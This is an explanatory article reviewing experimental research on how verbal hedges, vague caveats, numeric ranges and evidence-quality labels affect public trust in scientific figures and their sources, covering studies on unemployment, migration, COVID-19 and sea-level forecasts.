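# How hedged and numerically uncertain scientific claims affect audience trust

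## What counts as a hedge, and what "trust" measures

Uncertainty communication means telling an audience how certain a claim is. Scientists, statistical offices, doctors and government agencies do it whenever they attach a caveat, a margin of error or a probability to a statement. Psychologists, risk analysts and communication scholars study how audiences respond, mostly through experiments in which people read a short text with or without some expression of uncertainty, then answer questions about the text and its source.

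Many scientists and policy makers expect that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent and make people trust them less. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that such openness might build trust instead. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues looked for evidence on both views in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019). They found it limited and scattered, in part because "communicating uncertainty" can mean anything from giving a range for the number of tigers in India to mentioning a contaminated DNA sample in a criminal trial. People who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe must also decide how much doubt to voice, but events have not yet shown whether they are right.

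### One claim in eight wordings

Suppose an engineer tells the residents of a port town that sea level there will rise 40 cm by 2100. The claim and the figures in its variants are invented.

| Wording | Form | What the doubt concerns | Type, by cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level at the port will rise 40 cm by 2100. | Bare claim | No doubt stated | None |
| It will rise about 40 cm. | Hedge | The number (direct) | No cause given |
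| It may rise 40 cm. | Hedge | Whether the rise happens (direct) | No cause given |
| It will rise 40 cm, though it could be higher or lower. | Unquantified uncertainty statement | The number (direct) | No cause given |
| It will rise 40 cm (range 25 to 60 cm). | Numeric range | The number (direct) | Technical |
| There is a 70% chance that it will rise at least 40 cm. | Probability | Whether the rise happens (direct) | Technical |
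| It will rise 40 cm, but tide records at the port cover only 30 years. | Caveat about evidence | The evidence (indirect) | Knowledge-gap |
| It will rise 40 cm, though some scientists disagree. | Report of disagreement | The number or the evidence | Consensus |

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim without giving a number. In "the sea may rise about 40 cm", "about" makes the figure less precise, and "may" allows that the sea might not rise at all. An unquantified uncertainty statement, such as "the rise could be higher or lower", expresses the doubt in a full sentence, so readers are less likely to miss it, but it doesn't indicate whether the difference could be 2 cm or 2 metres. Papers often call all of these "verbal uncertainty". Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, use that term only for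 the explicit statements, and warn that other authors apply it to words like "approximately" and "likely".

"Likely" is hard to classify because the speaker may have an exact number in mind. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. In a study that van der Bles and colleagues describe, the typical reader took the phrase to mean roughly 65 to 75%.

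A numeric range can describe either a quantity, as in "25 to 60 cm", or a probability, as in "a 60 to 80% chance of at least 40 cm". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* separates the two.

The engineer could sound more confident than the bare claim does by explicitly denying any uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues rank expressions of direct uncertainty on a nine-step scale, with a full probability distribution at the most precise end. In descending order, the rest of the scale includes confidence intervals, rounded ranges, qualifying words, a mere mention that uncertainty exists, no mention of uncertainty, and explicit denial. Their example of denial is an August 2002 speech in which the US vice president, Dick Cheney, said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction.

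### Where the doubt lies and what causes it

Direct uncertainty is about the number or claim itself, while indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the evidence behind it. For example, a resident who hears that the tide records cover only 30 years learns that the evidence for the estimate is limited, but not how far off the estimate might be.

One message can convey both direct and indirect uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues give the example of a review of immunotherapy after surgery or radiotherapy for cancer. The reviewers estimated that the treatment cut the risk of dying over a fixed period by 6%, with a 95% confidence interval running from a 17% cut to a 6% increase. That wide interval indicates considerable direct uncertainty. The reviewers also graded the evidence as high quality, the top of a four-step scale, which means little indirect uncertainty. A reader can therefore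 rely on the interval, which leaves open whether the treatment helps at all.

When an institution doesn't separate the strength of the evidence from the size of the risk, people can confuse the two. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence of a link is equally convincing for both. The category doesn't show how much cancer either one causes, but many people read it as if it did.

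Some uncertainty can be reduced by learning more, and some can't. Before a coin toss, the result is a matter of chance, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the result is fixed but unknown, which they call epistemic uncertainty. The probability of heads is one half in both cases. Barack Obama faced both kinds of uncertainty when he decided whether to attack the compound where US intelligence suspected Osama bin Laden was living. Bin Laden's presence was a fact that Obama didn't know, while the success of the mission still depended partly on chance. Sea-level forecasts also involve both kinds. Scientists can learn more about how ice sheets respond to warming, but some of the weather in 2100 will remain a matter of chance until it happens.

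Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sort messages into four types by the cause the speaker gives for the doubt. Deficient uncertainty is an admission that something is not known or not yet studied, as in their sample wording, "although much remains unknown and more research is still needed". The short tide records are another example. "Knowledge-gap uncertainty" is a plainer name for this type, and a better one than "epistemic", which some papers use for it but van der Bles and colleagues use for everything people could in principle find out. Technical uncertainty is imprecision of measurement or estimation, which speakers usually express as a range, a margin of error or a probability. Consensus uncertainty is disagreement among experts or conflict between findings. Scientific uncertainty is the general possibility that later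 research may overturn any finding. The engineer would express it by saying that 40 cm is the best current estimate and may change.

"About", "may" and "it could be higher or lower" fit none of the four cleanly, because they give no reason for the doubt. Listeners have to supply their own, and may think of the difficulty of forecasting or of an engineer who has not done the work. The cause also matters for the results, since consensus and technical uncertainty had quite different effects in Gustafson and Rice's review.

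### Trust in what, or in whom

Trust in the claim is how reliable listeners think the statement or number is. Trust in the source is how competent and honest they think the speaker or institution is. A resident of the port can doubt the 40 cm figure and still think the engineer is careful and truthful.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) measured trust in a number separately from trust in its source, using a series of experiments on news-style texts. They asked participants how reliable and how trustworthy the number was. The two answers were nearly the same, so they averaged them. They then asked how trustworthy the writers of the report were or, in later experiments, how trustworthy the civil servants responsible for the figure were.

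Recchia, Moser and Freeman (2024), in *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, draw on a model that further divides trust in the source into ability, benevolence (whether the source means well) and integrity. They point out that admitting uncertainty may raise perceived integrity but, for some listeners, lower perceived ability. If these effects offset each other, researchers who ask only "how trustworthy is this source?" could find no change.

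Ordinary readers may not keep the parts of trust separate. When van der Bles and colleagues asked readers of a BBC News article to rate official statisticians on competence and on trustworthiness, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Those readers thought well of the statisticians to begin with, rating them above 5 out of 7 on both, and people who start out suspicious may distinguish more between the two.

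Agreeing with a claim is different from trusting its source. A fisherman who has watched the harbour flood more often each winter may agree that the sea is rising while thinking the engineer is a fool. Acting on advice is a further step, since a resident can trust the engineer completely and still refuse to pay for a sea wall because 2100 is too far away. Recchia and colleagues measured this step directly by asking participants to imagine a diagnosis of kidney cancer and choose between monitoring and surgery, before and after seeing an online tool that predicted outcomes. The researchers could then count how many people switched, separately from how much they said they trusted the tool, its numbers or the algorithm behind it.

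Reviews of the field measure different reactions. Gustafson and Rice (2020) record a "negative effect" whenever a message significantly lowers belief, perceived credibility or the intention to follow advice. Their earlier experiment, *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics* (2019), tested those three outcomes separately. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, count only trust in the source. If a caveat made people doubt a number without changing their opinion of the scientist, it would count as a negative effect in the 2020 review but not in the 2026 one.

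### When lower trust is the correct response

Lower trust in a claim can be an accurate response to its uncertainty. In one mock news article by van der Bles and colleagues, UK unemployment had fallen by 116,000 in a year, and some participants also saw a range of 17,000 to 215,000. The single figure gives readers reason to think the fall was substantial. Readers who also see the range learn that the fall may have been close to nothing, so they should rely less on the 116,000 figure. Van der Bles and colleagues call this adjustment reasonable. In an exploratory analysis of another experiment, they found that uncertainty messages lowered trust in a number entirely by making people see the number as more uncertain.

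Whether a range should raise or lower trust in a figure depends on what the reader believed beforehand. A statistician could argue that it should raise trust because it adds information, and a reader who had assumed that official figures are mostly guesswork could sensibly trust the figure more. But a reader who took 116,000 as exact should trust it less after seeing the range.

Too much trust can also do harm. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. The original intelligence assessments warned that some of the evidence was limited, and the Butler Review, an official inquiry of 2004, concluded that the dossier did not make those warnings clear enough. After the invasion, investigators found no active weapons of mass destruction. Readers had trusted the dossier's claims more than the evidence justified, and restoring a few caveats would have appropriately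 lowered that trust.

Lower trust in the source is harder to defend. If the evidence leaves a range of 25 to 60 cm, an engineer who says so is reporting it correctly, and a resident who trusts the engineer less for it is penalising accuracy. Lower trust is justified if a better engineer could have given a narrower range. Listeners can rarely tell the difference at the time, so calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often a speaker is right, becomes useful to them only once the outcome is known.

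### The same range, honest and incompetent

An early set of studies found both reactions to a single message. Johnson and Slovic (1995), in *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, gave people in Eugene, Oregon, mock news stories about "butydin", an imaginary chemical from an abandoned waste site. In each story the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the added risk of cancer from contaminated drinking water, for instance one in a thousand. Some versions added that the true risk could be anywhere from zero to ten times the estimate.

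Johnson and Slovic's longer report to the agency, *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (1994), gives the detailed figures. In the study with the clearest reactions, 180 people read one story each, and only 92 could say correctly afterwards whether it gave a risk and whether that risk was a single number or a range. Among the 56 of these who had read a range, 66% agreed that discussing how much the risk might vary made the agency seem more honest, and 34% agreed that it made the agency seem less competent.

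Comments from two small focus groups help to explain the pattern. One participant called the EPA "the honest imbeciles". Another had always assumed that official estimates were vastly uncertain and was encouraged to see a range at last. A range should raise trust among readers like this one. Other participants suspected politics and wondered whether an agency without the money to clean up a site would stress the chance that the risk was zero.

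A later summary, Johnson and Slovic (2003), *Public Response to Uncertainty in Environmental Risk Estimates*, adds a survey of New Jersey residents who lived near factories. The researchers asked them why industry experts had given a range of risks instead of one number. The most common answers were that the experts did not know the risk (44%) and that they were being deceptive (32%). Only 15% mentioned problems with data or analysis, the reason a scientist would probably give.

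### Control groups and effect size

The 66% figure comes from people who had read a range and said it made the agency seem more honest, so it doesn't show how honest they would have thought the agency without it. Measuring that requires a control group, assigned at random, that reads the same text without the uncertainty. Johnson and Slovic made this comparison in a further study with 217 people and found that the range made no significant difference to ratings of the agency's honesty or competence. The small differences leaned towards "less competent, more truthful", but chance could easily have produced them. Readers' general attitudes, such as how serious they thought local environmental health problems were, predicted the ratings much better.

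In the first experiment by Kerr and colleagues, even the control group read a hedge. Its text said that "about 17%" of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. The researchers kept "about" because the sentence read more naturally with it and because earlier experiments suggested that a single word of this kind changes little. Strictly speaking, the experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a range or an explicit statement of uncertainty to "about".

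When a study has a control group, the size of an effect can be expressed as d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. In the second experiment by Kerr and colleagues, British participants read an estimate of daily COVID-19 deaths and rated its trustworthiness from 1 to 7. The control group averaged 4.12, while a group that also read that the number was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower averaged 3.76. Dividing the 0.36-point difference by the standard deviation, about 1.44 in both groups, gives d = 0.25.

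Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that the average person in the control group trusted the number more than about 60% of the people who read the caveat did. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Because d does not depend on the length of the rating scale, researchers can use it to compare a study with 7-point answers to one with 4-point answers. Statistical significance, unlike d, depends heavily on the number of participants. With more than 10,000 people in their first experiment, Kerr and colleagues could detect a difference of 0.12 points on a 7-point scale.

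Two studies that report results in the same unit may still have measured different things, even when both only check whether readers noticed the uncertainty. A scoping review, *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026), found 68 different measures of uncertainty in 58 studies published between 1976 and 2024. Kerr and colleagues asked how certain or uncertain a number was. Beets, Brossard and Scheufele (2025), in *A Mixed-Methods Study of Public Understanding of Scientific Uncertainty*, began with focus groups to learn what non-experts mean by the term. The participants talked about the process of science, the contexts in which uncertainty arises and its impacts, a broader idea than the spread around a number.

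## Vague caveats compared with numerical ranges

Van der Bles and colleagues compared numeric ranges with statements of uncertainty that gave no numbers, in four survey experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website with a total of 5,780 people. Their results and a later study in 12 countries are the main evidence for the advice to express uncertainty in numbers rather than words.

### Four survey experiments

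In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. The unemployment text reported that "an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed". The control group read nothing more. A second group also saw "(minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000)", and a third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

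Both caveats made readers see the number as more uncertain, with average ratings of 4.14 in the control group, 4.78 with the range and 5.82 with the vague sentence. Trust in the number, on a 7-point scale, was 4.52 in the control group and 3.51 after the sentence, a large drop (d = 0.75). It was 4.31 after the range, a difference from the control group that could be due to chance. Trust in the writers of the report also fell from 4.55 to 4.19 after the sentence, but did not change after the range. The topic made no meaningful difference, though the researchers had picked global warming partly because British opinion on it was split.

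However, the range gave more information than the sentence. It extended about 5% either side of the estimate, which is fairly narrow, whereas people who read the sentence had to guess how large the uncertainty was.

The second experiment, with 877 people and only the unemployment text, tested whether the size of the uncertainty mattered. Some participants saw a range half as wide as the original or twice as wide. Others read that the figure could be "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. People who read about more uncertainty did not rate the number as significantly more uncertain. Trust in the source averaged 4.34 for the smallest uncertainty, 4.01 for the middle one and 4.23 for the largest, rather than declining steadily as one would expect if readers had noticed the size.

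Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that, without context, people couldn't tell whether a spread of 142,000 unemployed people was large or small. They concede that this doesn't explain why "a lot" had no different effect from "slightly". Shallow reading may be part of the explanation. When the researchers asked participants to recall the main figure, 54% got it right and another 30% gave a sensible approximation, so probably few also remembered the two ends of a range.

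The third experiment compared eight versions of the mock news article about unemployment falling by 116,000, including a control, with about 150 readers each.

| Caveat | Did readers see more uncertainty than the control group? | Change in trust in the number (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| "by an estimated 116,000" | No | +0.13 |
| "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" | Yes | −0.10 |
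| "there is a range around this figure: could be somewhat higher or lower" | Yes | −0.37 |
| "some uncertainty around this figure: It could be somewhat higher or lower" | Yes | about −0.5 |
| "by between 17,000 and 215,000" | Yes | about −0.5 |
| "by 116,000 (±99,000)" | Yes | about −0.5 |
| "by an estimated 116,000 (±99,000)" | Yes | about −0.5 |

Only the four drops of about half a point were statistically significant, and three of them came from numerical caveats. Since "±99,000" and "between 17,000 and 215,000" describe the same interval, a difference in information can't explain the gap between a loss of 0.10 and a loss of 0.5. Readers may find "±" off-putting, or they may need a central figure. With 150 people per version, some of the pattern may also be due to chance.

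Readers rated the figure as no more uncertain when it was described as "estimated" than when it was not. In the next experiment, the word "around" made no difference either. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has since warned that adding "estimated" is not enough to make readers realise that there is a range behind a figure. Such hedges don't reduce trust in the speaker, but only because readers don't notice the doubt.

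For the fourth experiment, the researchers preregistered their predictions and recruited 1,050 people who matched the UK population by age, gender and region. The topic was more contentious: net migration from the EU, given as 101,000 for 2017. The caveats were "around 101,000", "(range between 68,000 and 132,000)", "(±33,000)" and the sentence "there is uncertainty around the exact figure—it could be higher or lower". Only the sentence significantly lowered trust in the number, from 3.90 to 3.28. This time, "±" did not detectably lower trust. No version changed trust in the civil servants responsible for the statistics. Participants who favoured immigration trusted the number and the civil servants more than those who opposed it, but caveats changed trust by similar amounts in both groups.

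Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled the four experiments. The unquantified statement lowered trust in the number by d = 0.55, and the range lowered it by d = 0.15. If trust scores again follow a bell curve, the average person in the control group trusted the number more than about 71% of those who read the statement and 56% of those who saw the range. The statement also lowered trust in the source by d = 0.21, while the range had almost no effect (d = −0.03).

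The loss of 0.15 is small but real, though none of the four experiments was large enough to establish it alone. It applies only to numeric uncertainty given as a range in brackets after a central estimate, because the researchers pooled only the formats that appeared in all four experiments. The average excludes the "±" versions and the range without a central figure, which did badly in the third experiment. Van der Bles and colleagues make a correspondingly narrow recommendation, to give the central estimate with a range.

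### On the BBC News website

Paid survey-takers know they are being studied and read what they are given, so the researchers worked with BBC journalists to test how ordinary readers responded to a real article about the UK labour market, published on 15 October 2019. Visitors were randomly assigned to read that unemployment "rose to 3.9%", "rose to an estimated 3.9%" or "rose to an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". A link in the article led to a two-minute survey.

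After exclusions, 1,531 people took part. The researchers dropped 163 people because an update to the story briefly showed everyone the control version. Readers who saw the range rated the figure as slightly more uncertain than the control group did (3.56 against 3.31, d = 0.19), and "estimated" again made no significant difference. Trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist was the same across the three versions.

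The result is reassuring about ranges, but about three quarters of the participants were men, about three quarters had a degree, and a range of 0.2 percentage points either way is unlikely to alarm readers. The experiment also can't show whether ranges work better than vague statements, because no version of the article included a vague statement. The Nuffield Foundation, which funded the research, announced the findings in *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, which recommends the wording from the BBC article, "estimated" followed by a range.

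### Twelve countries in the first months of COVID-19

Kerr and colleagues repeated the comparison with far more people, surveying 10,519 adults in 12 countries, including China, Japan, Mexico and Sweden, between March and May 2020. Everyone read the text with the "about 17%" figure for hospital care. One group also saw "(range between 10% and 34%)". Another also read that there was "some uncertainty about that percentage, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

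The order of the results was the same, but the differences were smaller. Trust in the number started at 4.28 on the 7-point scale. The range lowered it by 0.15 points (0.11 standard deviations) and the vague sentence by 0.26 (0.19 standard deviations). The vague sentence also lowered trust in the people responsible for the number by 0.12 points, while the range lowered it by 0.06, which was not significant. Which version people read accounted for 0.6% of the variation in their trust in the number. Starting levels of trust differed a good deal between countries, but the caveats had much the same effect everywhere, with the partial exception of South Korea, where the range lowered trust more.

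In the earlier pooled results, the vague caveat reduced trust in the number nearly four times as much as the range did, but in the 12 countries it reduced trust less than twice as much. One likely reason is that the caveat raised ratings of uncertainty by only 0.38 points in the 12 countries, compared with 1.68 in van der Bles and colleagues' first experiment. The rise was larger than average in the UK and the US and smaller in France, so studies of British samples may overestimate how strongly people react to a vague caveat.

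Neither team found that any caveat significantly raised trust in the number or the source above the control group's. Ranges did little harm, but these experiments do not support the hope of O'Neill and others that openness about uncertainty will win trust. They do not rule out that it does so over a longer period than a survey lasts.

### Words or vagueness

Kerr and colleagues conclude that communicators should use numbers instead of words where they can. Scimex passed this advice to journalists under the title *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, on a page that reproduces the Royal Society's media release. But the release blames the loss of trust on "vague expressions of uncertainty", and verbal expressions are not necessarily vague.

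"It could be somewhat higher or lower" differs from "Range between 10% and 34%" in using words instead of figures and in setting no limits. Both properties changed together in every comparison, so the results can't show which of them reduced trust. Separating them would require at least two more versions, one that gives limits in words ("it could be as low as one in ten or as high as one in three") and one that gives a figure but leaves the uncertainty open ("at least 10%"). If audiences trusted the first as much as the bracketed range, then vagueness is the problem, and a radio presenter who can't read out brackets could state the limits in words instead. Neither team ran this test. Kerr and colleagues acknowledge that their verbal version was also vague and ask readers to bear it in mind, but they don't repeat the caution in their closing advice.

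The sentence also contained the word "uncertainty" and stood on its own, while the range did not use the word and appeared in brackets, where readers can skip it. The third experiment by van der Bles and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of the word, because one sentence said "a range around this figure" instead of "some uncertainty around this figure". Trust fell by 0.37 points with that wording, compared with about 0.5 with "uncertainty", a difference too small to support a conclusion.

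Other studies suggest that expressing uncertainty in words doesn't in itself reduce trust. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) describes experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark in which a forecaster called an event "unlikely", gave it a 20% chance or gave it a 10% to 30% chance. Before participants knew the outcome, they found the three forecasters about equally credible. "Unlikely" gives a rough idea of quantity, which "could be higher or lower" doesn't. Collins and Mandel doubt that such short scenarios gave people enough information to judge credibility, so the lack of a difference is weak evidence that the three formats are equally credible.

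Galvão and Mitchell (2022), in *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, tested verbal caveats that gave a reason for the uncertainty. They showed the latest estimate of growth in gross domestic product to more than 3,000 British adults in 2018 and more than 4,000 in 2020. Some participants also read that the estimate would probably change as more information came in, while others saw an interval or a chart. None of these reduced trust in the statistical office. The reason may have kept the unquantified caveat from reducing trust, because it presented revision as a normal result of new data. But a verbal caveat without a reason clearly reduced trust in the source in only the first of van der Bles and colleagues' four experiments, so the reason may have made no difference.

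In Galvão and Mitchell's surveys, numbers gave people a better idea of how large the uncertainty was. In 2020, when GDP was reported to have fallen by 21.7%, people who saw only that figure said, on average, that results across a span of 12.6 percentage points wouldn't surprise them. Past revisions to such estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Intervals and charts narrowed the span sharply, but most people still couldn't identify the chance that the true figure lay close to the published one. About 10% of the control group picked the right answer, and the interval and the bell curve raised that share by between 3 and 7 percentage points. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, also recommend numeric probabilities for clarity, because words like "likely" don't allow fine distinctions, a reason that doesn't depend on how numbers affect trust.

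The trust argument for ranges is weaker, because a range may lower trust less than a vague caveat simply by conveying less doubt. A rough check is to divide each one's effect on trust by its effect on perceived uncertainty. In van der Bles and colleagues' pooled results, the vague caveat raised perceived uncertainty by d = 0.88 and lowered trust in the number by 0.55, a ratio of about 0.6. The range's ratio was about 0.35 (0.43 and 0.15), so it seems to have lowered trust less for the doubt it conveyed. In the 12 countries that advantage disappears, with ratios of about 0.7 for the caveat and about 0.9 for the range. There the range lowered trust less overall because it conveyed less doubt.

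Whether that counts in its favour depends on how much doubt was appropriate. The upper end of "10% to 34%" is twice the central estimate of 17%, which should make readers quite unsure of the 17%. But participants who saw the range rated the number only 0.17 points more uncertain than the control group did.

### Labels for the quality of the evidence

All of these caveats concerned the number itself, but many organisations also grade the evidence behind it with a short label such as "high quality" or "low quality". Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, tested such labels on 6,489 people in the UK between April and July 2020. Participants read how many of every 100 people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die (8, in the first study). The control group read nothing about the evidence.

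In the first study, with 1,942 people, one group read that the quality of the evidence was "uncertain" because experts disagreed, and another read that it was "uncertain" because data were lacking. Both groups trusted the figure less than the control group did (d = 0.24 and d = 0.28, respectively). They also said they would rely on it less in their own decisions and that the government should too (d of about 0.2).

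The second study, with 2,155 people, tested statements that the evidence was good or of unknown quality. Trust rose by d = 0.24 when the text called the evidence "fairly certain" because experts agreed, and by a non-significant 0.13 when the stated reason was plentiful data. Trust fell by 0.36 in a further group who read that the quality "could be high or could be low", although that wording is literally neutral.

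The third study compared the labels among 2,392 people in eight groups. The label "low" alone reduced trust by d = 0.31, and "high" alone raised it by d = 0.16, which was not significant. People who read that the quality could be high or low responded much as if it were low. Adding a reason, either expert disagreement or missing data, made no significant difference.

Schneider and colleagues emphasise that labelling evidence as poor has a larger effect than labelling it as good. People may weigh a warning more heavily than a reassurance, or they may assume that a scientific-sounding figure rests on good evidence unless told otherwise, so they learn nothing new from a "high" label. For trust, this asymmetry is less clear. Across the first two studies, expert agreement raised trust by 0.24 and expert disagreement lowered it by the same amount, though the studies took place a month apart and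 with different death rates. The asymmetry is clearer in whether people said they would use the figure. Labels for good evidence had practically no effect on this, while most of the labels for poor or unknown quality made people less likely to say they would use it.

These results also bear on the choice between words and numbers. The label "high" did not reduce trust, while "low" reduced it about as much as the deliberately ambiguous label did, even though "low" has a definite meaning. People seem to have reacted to how bad the news was, and to have counted "we don't know" as bad news. Readers may likewise take "it could be somewhat higher or lower" as a warning about the figure, when the writer meant only to be candid about its precision. This is a guess, since no one has tested both kinds of caveat in the same experiment.

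Schneider and colleagues point out that leaving out the label also has a drawback, since people may then trust weak evidence more than it deserves. Their surveys don't show how a label affects the reputation of whoever issues it, because the text named no source and the questions were only about the figure.

### One reading of an official figure

In the survey experiments and on the BBC website, people answered questions within minutes of reading a single text, and no one checked a week later whether they remembered the caveat. Statistical offices publish figures every month, and readers who see a range 30 times may start to ignore it, or may come to expect one and distrust figures without it. Participants also had no other source, whereas people in studies of advisers who give ranges can follow a more definite adviser.

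The experiments used figures for unemployment, migration, tigers and hospital admissions, which can be counted or sampled and given a range by a known procedure. According to the review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, numbers are credible partly because they suggest measurement and calculation, and so an expert speaker. Numbers can also reduce credibility. The review describes Budescu and Wallsten's congruence principle, which holds that a statement should be only as precise as its subject allows, so a speaker who gives an exact prediction of something incalculable loses credibility. A range partly avoids this problem because it is openly approximate. But a range from someone's judgment looks the same on the page as one from a labour survey, and these experiments tested only ranges from data and statistical models.

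Van der Bles and colleagues accept that people may struggle more with uncertainty about the future than with uncertainty about measurable facts, and that their texts avoided emotional subjects such as a reader's own health. Kerr and colleagues' second experiment covered predicted as well as present COVID-19 deaths, and a range again did no detectable harm to trust. In its *Paper Summary*, AI Impacts, a research group that forecasts advanced AI, read the experiments of van der Bles and colleagues as evidence that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public is fine, but noted that those experiments had not tested what happens when someone attaches a probability to a belief.

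## Forecasts, and uncertainty without limits

Most of the figures in those experiments described the present. People might judge uncertainty differently when it concerns something nobody can measure yet, such as next week's deaths or the sea level in 2100.

### More doubtful, or easier to forgive

Kerr and colleagues set out two rival predictions. The first is that a forecast should start out with less trust than a current figure, and that a caveat might damage that trust more. People tend to trust a number less when it seems more uncertain, and they already see claims about the future as less certain than claims about the present. They also rate claims about the climate in 100 years as less certain than claims about next year's. The second prediction is that a caveat might do less damage to a forecast, because people may be less likely to blame officials for the uncertainty. A listener may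 wonder why no one counted if officials aren't sure how many people died last week, but can put uncertainty about next week's deaths down to the future being unpredictable.

The predictions conflict less than they seem to, because the argument from doubt is mainly about trust in the claim and the argument from forgiveness is about trust in the source.

Kerr and colleagues knew of no experiment that had compared present and future figures directly, so they ran one in May 2020 with 2,309 UK adults. Half read that the average number of COVID-19 deaths over the past week was "about 555 per day", and half read that "about 591 per day" were expected in the coming week. In each half, a third read only the figure, and another third also saw a range (439 to 698 for the past week, 371 to 1,081 for the coming one). The rest read almost the same vague sentence as people in the 12-country study.

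Without any caveat, people rated the forecast as more uncertain than the current figure (3.99 against 3.72 on a 7-point scale) but trusted the two equally. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by similar amounts whether the deaths were past or future. The range made no detectable difference (4.23 against 4.12 without it), and neither caveat changed trust in the people who produced the number.

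The extra doubt about the future therefore did not reduce trust in the forecast, which counts against the argument from doubt. These results don't really test the argument from forgiveness, that a caveat harms the speaker less when the subject is the future, because the caveats here didn't harm the speaker even when the subject was the past.

The vague sentence seemed to add less doubt to a forecast. It raised perceived uncertainty by 0.82 points for last week's deaths but only 0.45 for next week's, and readers ended up about equally unsure of both death figures. People may already be somewhat unsure of a forecast before they read the sentence.

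The current figure and the forecast differed in more than timing. Kerr and colleagues used real estimates from Imperial College London to avoid misleading people during the pandemic, so the forecast had a much wider range, with an upper end 83% above the central estimate, compared with 26% for the current figure. Readers barely reacted to either range. Even the forecast's range of 371 to 1,081 did not make it seem less certain than the number alone, which suggests that many people skipped the range or had already assumed something like it. The forecast also covered only one week ahead, and each of the six groups had fewer than 400 people, too few to reliably detect an effect much smaller than d = 0.26.

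### A projection that cost scientists trust

Americans reacted worse to a similar forecast in the same period. In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, Kreps and Kriner (2020) gave people an estimate of future COVID-19 deaths as either a single number or a range. Kerr and colleagues report that those who saw the range expressed less general trust in scientists. Kreps and Kriner concluded that a range may be more honest but "comes at a cost of eroding public confidence".

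Kreps and Kriner surveyed more than 6,000 US adults in five surveys in May and June 2020, according to Medical News Today's *Difficulties in communicating COVID-19 science made clear in new study*. Two of the surveys compared ways of presenting the models behind pandemic policy. "Catastrophizing" meant presenting the most damaging outcome as very likely, "weaponizing" meant using the models' uncertainty to discredit them, and a measured version acknowledged the uncertainty without doing either. Catastrophizing produced more trust in the short term than acknowledging uncertainty did. Kreps and Kriner still preferred the measured version because they warned that the gain in trust could become a loss if the predicted disaster didn't happen, but their surveys recorded only immediate reactions. Kreps also said that leaders and the media can acknowledge uncertainty without undermining confidence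 in science, which is hard to reconcile with the immediate drop in trust unless the remark concerned the longer run.

The British and American results can both be right. Kerr and colleagues asked how trustworthy "the people responsible for producing this number" were, whereas Kreps and Kriner's result concerns scientists in general. Someone who sees a wide range of possible deaths may find the modellers honest and still conclude that scientists know less about the virus than they had seemed to. Politics may also explain some of the difference, since American politicians, mostly on the right, were attacking the models at the time, and some readers may have taken a range as a concession to the critics. Kerr and colleagues' forecast experiment can't test this, because they ran it only in the UK.

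Kerr and colleagues also suggest that people may distrust very wide ranges, and cite Kreps and Kriner's result as a sign of this. But width can't be the whole explanation, because Kerr and colleagues' own range of 371 to 1,081 did no detectable harm.

Most other tests of forecasts have produced results similar to the British one. *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, describes a study in which Daoust and Bastien (2021) added confidence intervals to a chart of projected COVID-19 deaths. The intervals changed neither trust in the statistics nor support for public health measures. Stedtnitz and colleagues ran their own experiment in December 2020, giving 2,165 British adults an estimate of how safe or how effective a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine was. Adding a confidence interval did not significantly reduce belief in the figures or willingness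 to have the vaccine. But Morton and colleagues (2011) found that people were less willing to help the environment when the probability of extreme weather was given as a range instead of a single figure.

These researchers measured trust in a claim or willingness to act on it, so their results don't show whether giving a range lowers trust in scientists in general.

### Sea level with and without limits

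In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2019), Howe, MacInnis and colleagues found that giving a range with a prediction raised trust in scientists. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe explains why they expected this. People who read that tomorrow's high will be 67 °F already expect the actual temperature to be somewhere near 67. If they think about climate predictions the same way, scientists who admit that a prediction is inexact might seem more credible, even though people generally find confident speakers more persuasive.

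In 2013 the researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults and randomly assigned them to read one of three predictions. One group read only that global warming would raise sea levels by about 4 feet (1.2 metres) over the next 100 years. A second group also read a worst case of 7 feet, and a third read that worst case and a best case of 1 foot.

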